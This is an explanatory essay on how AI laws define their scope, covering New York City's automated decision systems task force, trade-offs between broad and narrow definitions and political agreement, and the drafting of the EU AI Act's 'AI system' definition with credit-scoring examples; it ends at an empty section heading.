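# Broad and narrow definitions in AI rules: coverage and political agreement

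## What a definition does in an AI law

Every law on artificial intelligence (AI) must specify what it applies to. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the bills on advanced AI in US state legislatures and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva all need wording that identifies certain software, companies or weapons. This wording, called the scope definition, sets out what a law covers, whom it binds, where it applies and when it takes effect. Most disputes over AI concern the first two.

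The definitions in an AI law determine which companies its duties apply to. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) discusses Article 9 of the EU's draft law, which requires a risk management process. This duty applies only to the "provider" (roughly, the firm that puts the product on the market) of an "AI system" that is "high-risk", a class the act defines partly by a list of uses. A company that falls outside any one of these terms does not have to comply with Article 9, regardless of how its product affects people.

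### New York City's task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill on the software that city agencies use to target services, impose penalties and direct policing. It would have required agencies to publish the source code. At a hearing, city officials doubted that this was feasible and warned of security risks. After negotiations, the council dropped every disclosure requirement, leaving only a task force with 18 months to write recommendations. The amended bill passed 47–0, as Richardson recounts in *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), and became law in January 2018 without the mayor's signature.

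The law defined an automated decision system as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that help to make decisions. An algorithm is any step-by-step procedure, so the definition is broad. In its final report, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) said that an employee who enters data in a spreadsheet, adds it up with a formula and looks at the total might be using such a system. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) reports that a city agency had raised the same objection at a hearing.

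The members took up the definition first, in the summer of 2018, and Richardson records that it remained their main business through the autumn and winter. In April 2019 the chairs told the council that the members had not agreed on the wording. Some members wanted to keep the broad definition so that it would cover every harmful system. Others feared that it would distract the city from the systems the council had in mind and make any recommendation unworkable. Albert Fox Cahn, who sat in for his employer, wrote in a Fast Company essay, *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*, that officials warned of rules for every calculator and Excel file and proposed to look only at algorithms and advanced machine learning. Cahn replied that some of the most powerful automation still runs on Excel or simple scripts. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next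 steps* gives the example of an Excel formula that weights the factors in a benefits decision and can change the applicant's life.

The task force never found a replacement for the law's definition. Its November 2019 report keeps that definition and offers criteria for deciding which systems deserve attention first, such as whether they use personal data and how much they could affect someone's liberty or money. The accompanying diagram shows the boundary of the category as a dotted line.

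The city also would not give members a list of the systems it used. They ended up reviewing four examples, which were a poor basis for a definition. Cahn blames this secrecy more than the wording of the definition. Little followed, and Julia Stoyanovich, a former member, said in NYU's *The US has failed to pass AI regulation* that the city was "not very far along five or six years after we started".

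### Breadth, coverage and depth

Suppose a city runs forty programs that handle benefit claims, and these cause 100 wrongful refusals a year. A fraud-scoring program built with machine learning causes 60 of them, and a spreadsheet that weights applicants' answers causes the other 40. The remaining 38 programs sort mail and print letters. To reduce wrongful refusals, the city council considers a rule for "machine-learning systems". The city has five such systems, the fraud scorer and four mail sorters.

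The breadth of this rule is the number of programs it takes in, which is five. Its coverage, the share of the harm that comes from things inside the definition, is 60 percent. The rule is under-inclusive because it leaves out the spreadsheet, and over-inclusive because it takes in four harmless mail sorters. A rule for "any computerized calculation" would have a breadth of forty and full coverage, but it would burden 38 harmless programs and give the people who run them a reason to oppose it. Depth is separate from both breadth and coverage, and measures how demanding the duties are, so a yearly outside audit is deeper than a one-page notice.

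The ideal rule would name only the fraud scorer and the spreadsheet, but the council would have to know in advance which two programs to name, and its knowledge could go out of date. If the benefits office moved its fraud scoring into a spreadsheet to escape the machine-learning rule, a shift called substitution, the rule's coverage would fall to zero even though its text stayed the same.

### Models, systems and compute

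New York argued about software in general. Newer laws often single out models, so some technical vocabulary is necessary.

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. How it does this depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. In training, a computer runs the model on a large body of data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Making software this way is called machine learning. Fine-tuning is further, usually much shorter, training that adapts an existing model, for instance to medical questions. An AI system is the working product, made up of one or more models and the interface, filters and other software around them. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them. Anyone can then download, run and fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

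California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI, defines a "frontier model" as one trained using more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The total number of FLOPs used to train a model is its training compute, which developers estimate from the model's size and data or from how long their chips ran.

One firm may train a model, a second fine-tune it and a third sell the finished system, so a legislature also has to decide who must comply. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats model developers, application deployers, supporting platforms and end users as separate stages. It advises policymakers to decide first which harm they want to address.

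### Schuett's six requirements

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett drew six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law. A definition must not be over-inclusive, because the EU's principle of proportionality forbids measures that go further than their aims require. It must not be under-inclusive, or the law will not achieve its purpose. It must be precise, and people without expert knowledge should be able to understand it. These two requirements rest on the EU principle of legal certainty and the American vagueness doctrine, under which a statute is invalid if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. As a matter of good drafting, a definition should also be practicable, so that an official can apply it easily using information normally at hand, and flexible enough to survive technical change.

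Definitions of "AI" do badly on this test. If AI means a machine that achieves goals, a chess program is AI, and few people want to regulate chess programs. A self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians would not count as AI, because it does not achieve its goal. Definitions that compare machines with human intelligence depend on what intelligence is, which people have long disputed.

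Later surveys support Schuett on over-inclusion. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel (2025) collected one hundred official documents from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions use wording that would cover a basic calculator. In *How VADER is your AI?*, Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024) checked proposals from the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Brazil against a set of sample technologies, and found that all of the proposals covered some that are not AI.

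Schuett advises leaving the word "AI" out of a law's scope and naming the sources of risk instead, whether a technique, a use or a capability. Paul Waller, a visiting fellow at the University of Bradford, also wants regulators to look at actions that may harm others, whatever technology people use. Schuett graded the options as follows.

| Does the definition meet the requirement? | "AI" | Technique | Use | Capability |
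|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

The second row deserves more attention than Schuett gives it, because none of his alternatives fixes under-inclusion. They mostly add precision. He proposes combining elements, as in a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning", which means training on examples labelled with the right answer. But each added condition narrows what the rule covers. If a police force used software that had learned to match faces in some other way, the rule would not apply, and the people the software misidentified would not be protected.

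### The case for a general term

Naming the sources of risk works when legislators know what those sources are. Waller would leave laboratory work largely alone until it reaches the public, but some AI laws place duties on the developer of a powerful model before anyone has put it to a particular use. Such a law can't name a use, and naming the technique may also cover thousands of harmless models, so the law needs a term for powerful models as a class.

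Schuett faces this difficulty with hypothetical systems that match or exceed people across most mental tasks. He doubts that listing uses would help much, and he warns against relying only on techniques because nobody knows which ones such systems will employ. He suggests a capability instead, "recursive self-improvement", which he defines as an agent's ability to improve its own performance iteratively. Read literally, this definition covers a chess program that gets better by playing against itself.

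Weitzel argues that nobody can write rules for a technology without saying what it is. Yet 32 of his 100 documents contain no definition. Many of these are declarations and strategies, such as the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Vagueness does little harm in these texts because they impose no duties.

O'Shaughnessy offers a more practical version, in which the legislature adopts a broad term that includes simple algorithms, and specialist agencies then write precise definitions for particular problems. The British exam scandal of 2020 illustrates the case for starting broad. Regulators used an algorithm to assign grades after the pandemic closed exam halls. The algorithm's methods were decades old, so a law limited to modern machine learning would not have covered it.

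This plan depends on agencies having the authority to fill in the details. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) concludes that Congress must now get its definitions right by itself. That goes a little too far, since Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term.

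The two camps disagree less than they seem to. The handbook's closing chapter recommends laws that never mention AI, where the purpose allows it, but accepts that definitions are often unavoidable. It adds that companion terms such as "deployer", "high-risk system" and "consequential decision" often do more to determine a law's reach. Schuett had called the term AI an "empty shell" in the EU's 2021 draft for much the same reason. A loose definition of AI does limited damage if a tighter term determines who bears the heavy duties, and most of the serious bargaining is over that tighter term.

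### The lines a drafter can draw

Drafters have eight main ways to draw that tighter line:

- Technique: how developers made the software. A rule could cover only reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward.
- Training compute: how much arithmetic the training took, as in SB 53.
- Generality: how wide a range of tasks a model can do. The EU AI Act has a category of "general-purpose" models.
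- Capability: what the software is able to do, such as handle physical objects.
- Developer size: the company's revenue, staff or customers. The EU's Digital Services Act does something similar for online platforms, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users.
- Use: the job people give the software, such as diagnosing patients or screening job applicants.
- Human involvement: how much of the decision a person makes.
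- Effect: what the outcome does to someone. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a test of this kind, which looks for a legal or "similarly significant" effect, such as a change in access to health care.

Most laws use several of these. Conditions joined by "and" make a definition narrower, and alternatives joined by "or" make it wider.

### Who has to agree

In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, must adopt the same text. Parliament votes by majority. The Council normally needs 15 states that together hold at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so one government cannot block a definition, but four or more with over 35 percent of the population can. The Parliament proposed changes to the AI Act's definition of AI, as did the French and Czech governments when each chaired the Council.

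A US state bill needs a majority vote in the legislature and then goes to the governor. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have regulated advanced AI models. New York's governor later signed the RAISE Act, which also regulates them. Both legislatures need two-thirds votes to override a veto, so a sponsor usually has to write a definition the governor will accept.

The Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 states parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a text, including a state that is building such weapons. Even an agreed protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it.

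## Why a wider definition can cost agreement

Suppose the city council from the earlier example begins with a rule that covers only the fraud-scoring program. The benefits office and the company that sold the program may object, but nobody else has much reason to. A council member then proposes adding spreadsheets that weight applicants' answers, because one of them also causes wrongful refusals. The wording that covers this spreadsheet also covers the ones that the housing and licensing offices use to rank applications, so both offices now have a reason to object.

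An office that a wider definition would bring under the rule can lobby against the whole bill. It can also ask for an exemption, which narrows the definition again, or for weaker duties, which keep the definition but require less of everyone it covers. New York City's council kept its broad definition but gave up the disclosure requirements.

The people who would benefit from a wider rule rarely lobby as hard as those who would have to comply with it. A housing office that screens applicants with a spreadsheet can work out what an audit will cost, but the applicants it will wrongly turn down next year do not yet know that they will be affected.

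Widening a definition can also win support. A company that the rule already covers may want its competitors covered too, and a civil rights group may back the bill only if it covers spreadsheets. Sponsors therefore have to consider each category separately, since some would lose the bill many votes and add little coverage.

### What each voting rule does to the price

In a hypothetical council of fifteen, a narrow bill has eleven supporters and loses two of them with each added category. If the bill needs a simple majority of eight, the sponsor can add one category and still pass it with nine votes, but a second would leave only seven. If it needs two-thirds, or ten votes, the sponsor can't add any categories. If it needs a unanimous vote, even the narrow bill fails unless the sponsor wins over the four members who oppose it.

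The voting rule also determines whose objections matter. Under a simple majority, the sponsor can ignore the seven most hostile members and bargain with the others. In the EU's Council, a category puts agreement at risk when it upsets several populous countries, because together they can block the text. Where a governor has a veto, one person's objection can defeat a bill that a comfortable majority supports, as it did with California's SB 1047.

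A wider definition threatens agreement most when a text needs consensus. Suppose each of the 128 states in the Geneva talks decides independently and has a 99 percent chance of accepting a text. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99^128, or about 28 percent. If a wider definition lowers each state's chance to 98 percent, the chance of consensus drops to about 8 percent. Either text would almost certainly win a majority vote. The calculation is only an illustration, because real governments do not decide independently and opposition often comes from the few that own or are building the weapons.

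Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, points out that a state that dislikes a treaty can refuse to sign it, or sign it and cheat, while a legislative district that loses a vote must still obey the law. Supporters of a wide definition can leave a forum that requires consensus and write a treaty without the objectors, as the states that banned cluster munitions in 2008 did, but that treaty does not cover the objectors' weapons.

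### Shallow treaties and high compliance

Much of the theory about this trade-off comes from research on treaties, where "breadth" usually means the number of member states, not the breadth of a definition. A treaty on armed drones could gain members, cover more kinds of drone or replace a reporting duty with a ban, and a government might accept any one of these changes while refusing the others.

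In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) examined the depth of treaties, meaning how much they require states to change their behavior. Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment, and had concluded that punishment matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states choose which treaties to write. A school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals may still make few mistakes if it plays easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments that are unwilling to punish one another may likewise agree only to what they would have done anyway.

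They therefore measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, even a strict duty can be shallow. A law requiring AI companies to publish safety reports changes little if every company it covers already publishes them.

In their tariff model, deeper cuts are harder to sustain. Without a treaty, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by keeping its own tariff while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets larger, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so each country must be ready to retaliate for longer. A 5 percent cut holds if retaliation lasts two periods, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's payoffs, but a wider definition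 can create the same problem if it adds something a state badly wants to keep.

Downs and colleagues give the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, from 1972, as an example of a shallow treaty. It froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles at a time when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Both countries could still add submarine-launched missiles and improve the missiles they had. The agreement was also narrow, because the arms race could continue in the categories it left out. In another case, negotiators reached consensus on a plan to protect the Mediterranean after removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then increased.

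The choice of what to regulate can also make enforcement easier. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

Some evidence points the other way. Downs and colleagues accept that later arms treaties made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, although they suspect that the end of the Soviet Union had already changed what both sides wanted. They also say they do not know whether states must sometimes choose between a demanding treaty and one with many members. Their argument about compliance is stronger, and it applies to AI laws too. A high compliance rate is poor evidence that a law has the right scope, because companies can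 easily obey a definition that leaves out whatever they wanted to do.

### Different duties for different members

In 1998 the same three scholars argued that treaties with many members at the start tend to be shallower. Gilligan illustrates the reasoning with eleven states, ordered from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. They vote by majority on a single limit. If all eleven join, the sixth state's preferred limit wins, but if only the first five join, the third state's stricter limit wins.

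This result depends on giving every member the same limit. In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes a treaty that can set a different limit for each member, and every state it invites must accept. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2.

| Pollution | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
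| State 1 (the proposer) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6.00 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Including the reluctant fifth state makes states 2, 3 and 4 cut more. They gain from its reductions, so the proposer can ask more of them before they would prefer to leave. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* reaches a similar conclusion about climate treaties, provided states give enough weight to the future.

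In Gilligan's model, State 5 joins the treaty only because its refusal would stop the whole treaty. It would be even better off staying out while the others cut. This is an important limit of the model, because most real treaties can take effect without every relevant state.

A scope definition is usually a single text for everyone, like the single limit in the eleven-state example. The duties attached to it can vary, so a legislature could keep a wide definition and give reluctant parties lighter duties instead of leaving them out. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same terms wastes incentives, because states' compliance costs differ, but that tailored agreements multiply negotiating costs. In an AI law, each level of duty also needs its own definition, so the parties may end up arguing over who belongs in the strictest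 level.

### Agreeing on words without agreeing on their meaning

Parties who cannot agree on a boundary can choose words that leave it open. The US Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that ambiguous language in a statute may result from compromise. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, describe treaty negotiators who make disputed provisions vague or add options and caveats. A bill on "dangerous AI" could win votes from one legislator worried about weapons and another thinking of software that screens job applicants.

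In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who disagree about a principle can often agree on a particular outcome. For example, one legislator may want to ban police facial recognition because it misidentifies people, and another because it identifies them too well, but both can vote for the ban. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein adds that people also agree on abstractions, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about much else.

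A definition can win agreement by being narrow and concrete or by being broad and vague. A definition that is both broad and precise is the hardest to agree on, because every party can see what it would lose. Evidence from environmental treaties is consistent with this. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) studied more than 200 global treaties and found that fewer countries ratified those with specific obligations. Monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect, while financial or technical assistance raised participation. The sample contains only completed treaties, so it leaves out disputes that prevented any agreement.

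A vague definition postpones deciding what a law covers. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls a law a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a standard if a court or agency does so afterwards. "Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs" is a rule, and "models that pose an unreasonable risk" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. Suppose lawmakers need 100 days to settle a boundary in advance, and a court needs 10 days for each later dispute. The standard saves work only if fewer than ten disputes arise.

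Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and detailed laws, since a rule can list dozens of cases and a standard can rest on one factor. If a compute threshold covers harmless models, the drafters may need a more detailed rule instead of a standard. However, Kaplow's analysis is about costs, and negotiators also need votes. A standard can attract both sides of a dispute because each hopes to win it later.

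In the United States, it may be unclear who will settle that dispute. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staffers about how Congress writes laws. According to a review in Jotwell, 99 percent said that drafters intend agencies to fill gaps about implementation details, but fewer than 40 percent said this about major policy questions. The survey did not ask about an agency's power to decide the limits of its own authority. Which AI companies a law binds looks more like a major policy question than an implementation detail. Since *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's answer.

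Vague wording can also weaken the rest of an agreement. Linos and Pegram studied an agreement that states had almost no chance to water down, so they could more easily separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the controversy behind it. Linos concludes that firm standards can change what states do, even in a non-binding agreement, while weak wording on disputed points at best does not help. Linos warns that in climate policy, governments may concentrate on firmly stated duties to limit climate change and neglect vaguer ones on adapting to it. If an AI law names some systems precisely and adds "other harmful systems", companies and regulators might likewise attend only to the named ones.

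*Convergent Flexibility* (2021) distinguishes flexible language that tends to produce consensus about a new technology from flexible language that leads to conflicting interpretations. For instance, most people would apply a speed limit for "vehicles" to a driverless car, but they might disagree about who its "driver" is.

### Putting numbers on the trade-off

A simple model with invented numbers can show when a narrow definition is the better bargain. The value of a proposal is

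V = P × B × D × (1 − s)

where P is the chance that it becomes law, B is its coverage and D is its depth, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last term, s, is the share of the covered risk that moves outside the definition because of the rule.

Suppose D is 1 and nobody moves anything to escape the rule, so s is 0. A broad rule with 90 percent coverage and a 20 percent chance of adoption scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. A narrow rule with 50 percent coverage and a 70 percent chance of adoption scores 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, almost twice as much.

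Substitution can reverse the narrow rule's lead. If a share s of what it covers moves outside the definition, its score becomes 0.35 × (1 − s), which falls below the broad rule's 0.18 once s passes about 0.49. The calculation assumes s is 0 for the broad rule because there is little outside it to move to. A narrow definition therefore works better when it covers something that is hard to replace. It would work poorly for the city, where the benefits office could rebuild its fraud scorer in a spreadsheet.

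The parties can also weaken the duties instead of narrowing the definition. If weaker duties raised the broad rule's chance of adoption to 70 percent, its score would be 0.7 × 0.9 × D, or 0.63 × D. This beats the narrow rule as long as D stays above about 0.56. A legislature could therefore do better with moderate duties for many systems than with strict duties for a few. But opponents may keep asking for weaker duties, and if D falls to zero, so does the broad rule's score, however many systems it covers.

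The formula leaves out the burden of regulating harmless systems, so it overstates the value of broad rules. It also treats its four terms as independent, but stricter duties give companies more reason to avoid the rules, so raising D may raise s as well as lower P.

### Several attempts

A sponsor can reintroduce a bill that fails. Suppose the sponsor does this every session until the bill passes, and its chances never change. By the fourth session, the broad rule has a 59 percent chance of being in force and an expected value of 0.53 for that session. The narrow rule is almost certainly in force by then, but its value is only 0.50. Added up over all sessions, the broad rule's expected value overtakes the narrow rule's in the seventh.

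Holding out for the broad rule can make sense if the legislature would never revisit the subject after passing a narrow law. But if it is as likely to widen the narrow law as to pass the broad one, with a 20 percent chance in each later session, passing the narrow law first gives a higher expected value in every session.

Passing a narrow law first could make the definition easier or harder to widen later. The law can create an agency whose staff learn where the gaps are, and the companies it covers may want their rivals covered too. But it can also persuade voters that legislators have dealt with the problem, while companies outside the definition grow and have more to lose from being covered.

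Research on treaties offers some support for starting small. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* uses a model in which a small group of members can grow large. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of states face a trade-off between membership and depth in their first trade agreement, but expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. Both works are about the number of members, so they are only indirect evidence that a narrow definition will widen.

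The chance of adoption is the hardest number to estimate. A failed vote shows only that one text failed in one session, and companies have reason to exaggerate how hard they will fight. In the one-session example, the broad rule matches the narrow one if its chance of passing is about 39 percent. A sponsor who can only estimate that chance at between 10 and 50 percent cannot tell which bill is better. The sponsor could learn more by introducing the broad bill and dropping categories as objections arrive, but this would also give opponents more time to organize.

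## Defining "AI system" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's prohibitions, duties for high-risk products and transparency rules apply only to an "AI system". A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and sets extra duties for the most powerful, presumed to include any trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs. For other software, the definition of "AI system" in Article 3(1) determines whether the act applies. The Commission, the Council and the Parliament each wrote a version of the definition between 2021 and 2023. They disagreed mainly about whether to include older statistical methods and rules written by people.

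### The Commission's list of techniques

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 covered software that generates content, predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", if its developers had used a technique listed in Annex I. The annex listed machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that specialists have written down; and statistical approaches, along with search and optimisation methods. Salvatore Scalzo of the Commission said in a presentation that the definition should be neutral enough to cover techniques nobody had developed yet.

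Almost any program that analyses data uses statistics, so the third entry made the definition very broad. Minimize Regret's blog post *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021) welcomed this, but most of the governments that commented on the definition did not. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper of comments from 17 member states, records Austria's complaint that the list would turn almost any modern software into AI. Belgium pointed out that randomised medical trials use statistical approaches, though few people would call them AI. Slovakia asked for one practical example of a true AI system that used only the techniques in the third entry. Portugal thought the definition was circular, because the annex was supposed to explain which techniques count as AI but named whole branches of computing instead.

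Governments proposed different ways to narrow the definition. Poland wanted to remove statistical techniques. Czechia wanted to leave out linear and logistic regression, which fit a formula to past data, and "simple" systems that follow fixed instructions from people. It thought these posed less risk than complex machine learning. Denmark wanted to require "a level of autonomy" and to state that codified rules are not AI. In a second working paper, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Ireland warned that the definition could capture "ordinary automated processes" and hamper innovation.

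Some of these complaints were really about the duties attached to the definition. Sweden feared that simple police databases would count as high-risk AI. The Netherlands objected that a broad definition, a long list of techniques and broad high-risk areas might together burden small firms whose algorithms did not threaten anyone's rights. A government with such concerns could accept a broad definition if the high-risk areas became narrower.

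### The Council's narrower text

Slovenia chaired the Council in late 2021 and offered the first compromise. According to Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, this compromise excluded traditional software that cannot pursue its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling".

In December 2022, the governments agreed on a common position that limited AI systems to those developed through machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches (Pingen, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023), which removed the statistical entry. A system also had to operate with "elements of autonomy" and infer how to achieve its objectives, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022). The employers' federation BusinessEurope supported the new definition but complained that the high-risk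 categories were still too wide.

Removing the statistical entry did not settle whether the definition covers regression. Statisticians have used regression for generations, but machine learning textbooks usually present it as a simple form of supervised learning. A company could therefore describe the same model as statistics or machine learning.

### Parliament and the OECD wording

Parliament preferred a definition that other countries already used. Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a Name?*, reported that Parliament was leaning towards the broad wording of NIST, the US standards agency. That wording closely resembled the definition of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Parliament's position of June 2023 dropped the list of techniques and described a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and generates outputs such as predictions or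 decisions. Unlike the Council's text, Parliament's definition did not require the system to infer anything.

In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition to describe a system that "infers" how to generate outputs. The EU's negotiators adopted nearly the same wording. This gave Parliament an international definition without an annex of techniques and let the Council keep the word "infers", which could separate AI from simpler software.

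| Version | Machine learning | Expert systems | Regression | Fixed rules written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | In | In | In | Disputed |
| Council, 2022 | In | In | Unclear | Out |
| Parliament, 2023 | In | In | Probably in | Unclear |
| Final act, 2024 | In | In | Unclear | Out |

### The final definition, element by element

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide Article 3(1) into seven elements. The Commission issued them in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

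1. The system must be "machine-based". This covers hardware and software, and the Commission would include quantum computers and even biological ones.
2. It must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The phrase suggests a demanding test, but a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the act, asks only for "some degree of independence" from human involvement. A program qualifies even if a person types in every input, as long as it produces the output by itself.
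3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which means that it may go on learning while people use it. Because of the word "may", a system that never changes after its release can still be AI.
4. It has "explicit or implicit objectives". A developer might program it to minimise prediction errors, or its goals might emerge from the training data.
5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
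6. The outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.
7. They "can influence physical or virtual environments". A virtual environment can be a flow of data, so this excludes very little.

A payroll program would meet most of these elements, so the definition relies almost entirely on the fifth to separate AI from other software. In ordinary usage, a model infers when it turns an input into an output. The Commission reads "infers how to" as also covering the stage when developers build the system and derive a model or algorithm from data. The recital names two kinds of technique that make this possible: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. These were the first two entries in the 2021 annex. The recital also says that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

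### What the guidelines exclude

The Commission lists four groups of software that fall outside the definition:

- Aids to mathematical optimisation: for instance, a model that speeds up a physics simulation or helps a satellite operator allocate bandwidth.
- Basic data processing: databases that filter customers by purchase, ordinary spreadsheets and programs that draw sales charts.
- Classical heuristics: rules of thumb for finding a good answer quickly, as in a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions without having learned from data.
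- Simple prediction: estimates such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

These exclusions address many of the governments' complaints from 2021, as well as Schuett's example of the chess program, but they do not follow from a single principle. One sign that a method belongs in the first group is many years of use, which has little to do with whether it harms anyone. The Commission also counts "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, although the excluded chess program works by searching. The Commission gives early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, but elsewhere refers to "non-AI medical device expert systems". A company with a product near the boundary would struggle to predict whether it counts as an AI system.

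### Three borderline cases

Consider a bank that uses logistic regression to decide who gets a loan. It feeds in records of past borrowers, and the software finds the formula that best predicts who failed to repay. Suppose the result is

z = −2 + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.5 × (years in current job)

and the estimated chance of default is 1 / (1 + e^−z). An applicant with four missed payments and one year in the job has a z of 0.7 and an estimated chance of about 67 percent. The bank refuses anyone above 50 percent, so it turns this applicant down.

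The guidelines suggest that the bank's model is outside the definition. The entry on optimisation names linear and logistic regression, and says such models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". Another passage excludes systems that perform no better than a basic statistical rule, even if they technically use machine learning. However, the bank's model doesn't speed up an optimisation, does more than compute an average, and fits the guidelines' own account of supervised learning. The bank could reasonably argue that its model is not an AI system, but a court might disagree.

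Whether the definition covers logistic regression matters because the act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and banks have relied on logistic regression for decades. If the definition leaves it out, the high-risk rules don't apply to one of the most common methods of credit scoring.

Now suppose a manager writes the scoring rules from experience, without analysing any data. Each applicant starts at −2, gains 0.8 for every missed payment and loses 0.5 for every year in the job, and the bank refuses anyone whose total is above zero. This system refuses exactly the same people as the regression, but it is not an AI system because a person defined all the rules. An expert system would qualify if it combined many encoded facts and rules to reach conclusions nobody had specified in advance, but the guidelines do not explain how much such reasoning is enough.

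A learned classifier is the easiest of the three cases, because the guidelines name spam filters and fraud detectors trained on labelled examples as AI systems. A spam filter's provider has almost no duties under the act, since filtering email is not a high-risk use, but the provider of a hiring tool built in the same way would face the full set of high-risk duties.

### The argument for a broad definition

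The computer scientist Joanna Bryson warned that a narrow definition would reward companies for relabelling their software or for switching to simpler methods that do equal harm. Renda and Engler made a similar case, pointing out that researchers had found racial and gender bias in computer programs from as early as the 1970s, and that an applicant rejected without explanation is no more able to understand a linear regression than a neural network. If the definition covered only machine learning, a developer could translate a trained model into step-by-step code and present it as ordinary software.

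The final act partly closes this loophole. If "infers" includes the stage at which developers build a system, translating the model afterwards should not change its status, because the rules did not come solely from people. The bank's manager could not then escape the act by copying the numbers out of a learned model. But an inspector who saw only the finished code might not be able to tell where the numbers came from.

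The act does much less to stop a company from using a simpler method from the start. Substitution is hardest where the task needs a large neural network, since nobody can write a chatbot's billions of weights by hand. It is easiest for tools that score people on a few facts, such as those for loans, job applications and benefits, which are also among the uses the act treats as high-risk. A second problem, raised by Renda and Engler, is that companies might choose a less accurate method only because it was unregulated.

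They also argued that a broad definition would prevent disputes about products that mix techniques. Like O'Shaughnessy, they wanted specialists to fill in the details, with a new AI Office working alongside each sector's regulators. The act created an AI Office, but companies still have to interpret a general definition that applies across all sectors.

### The high-risk list

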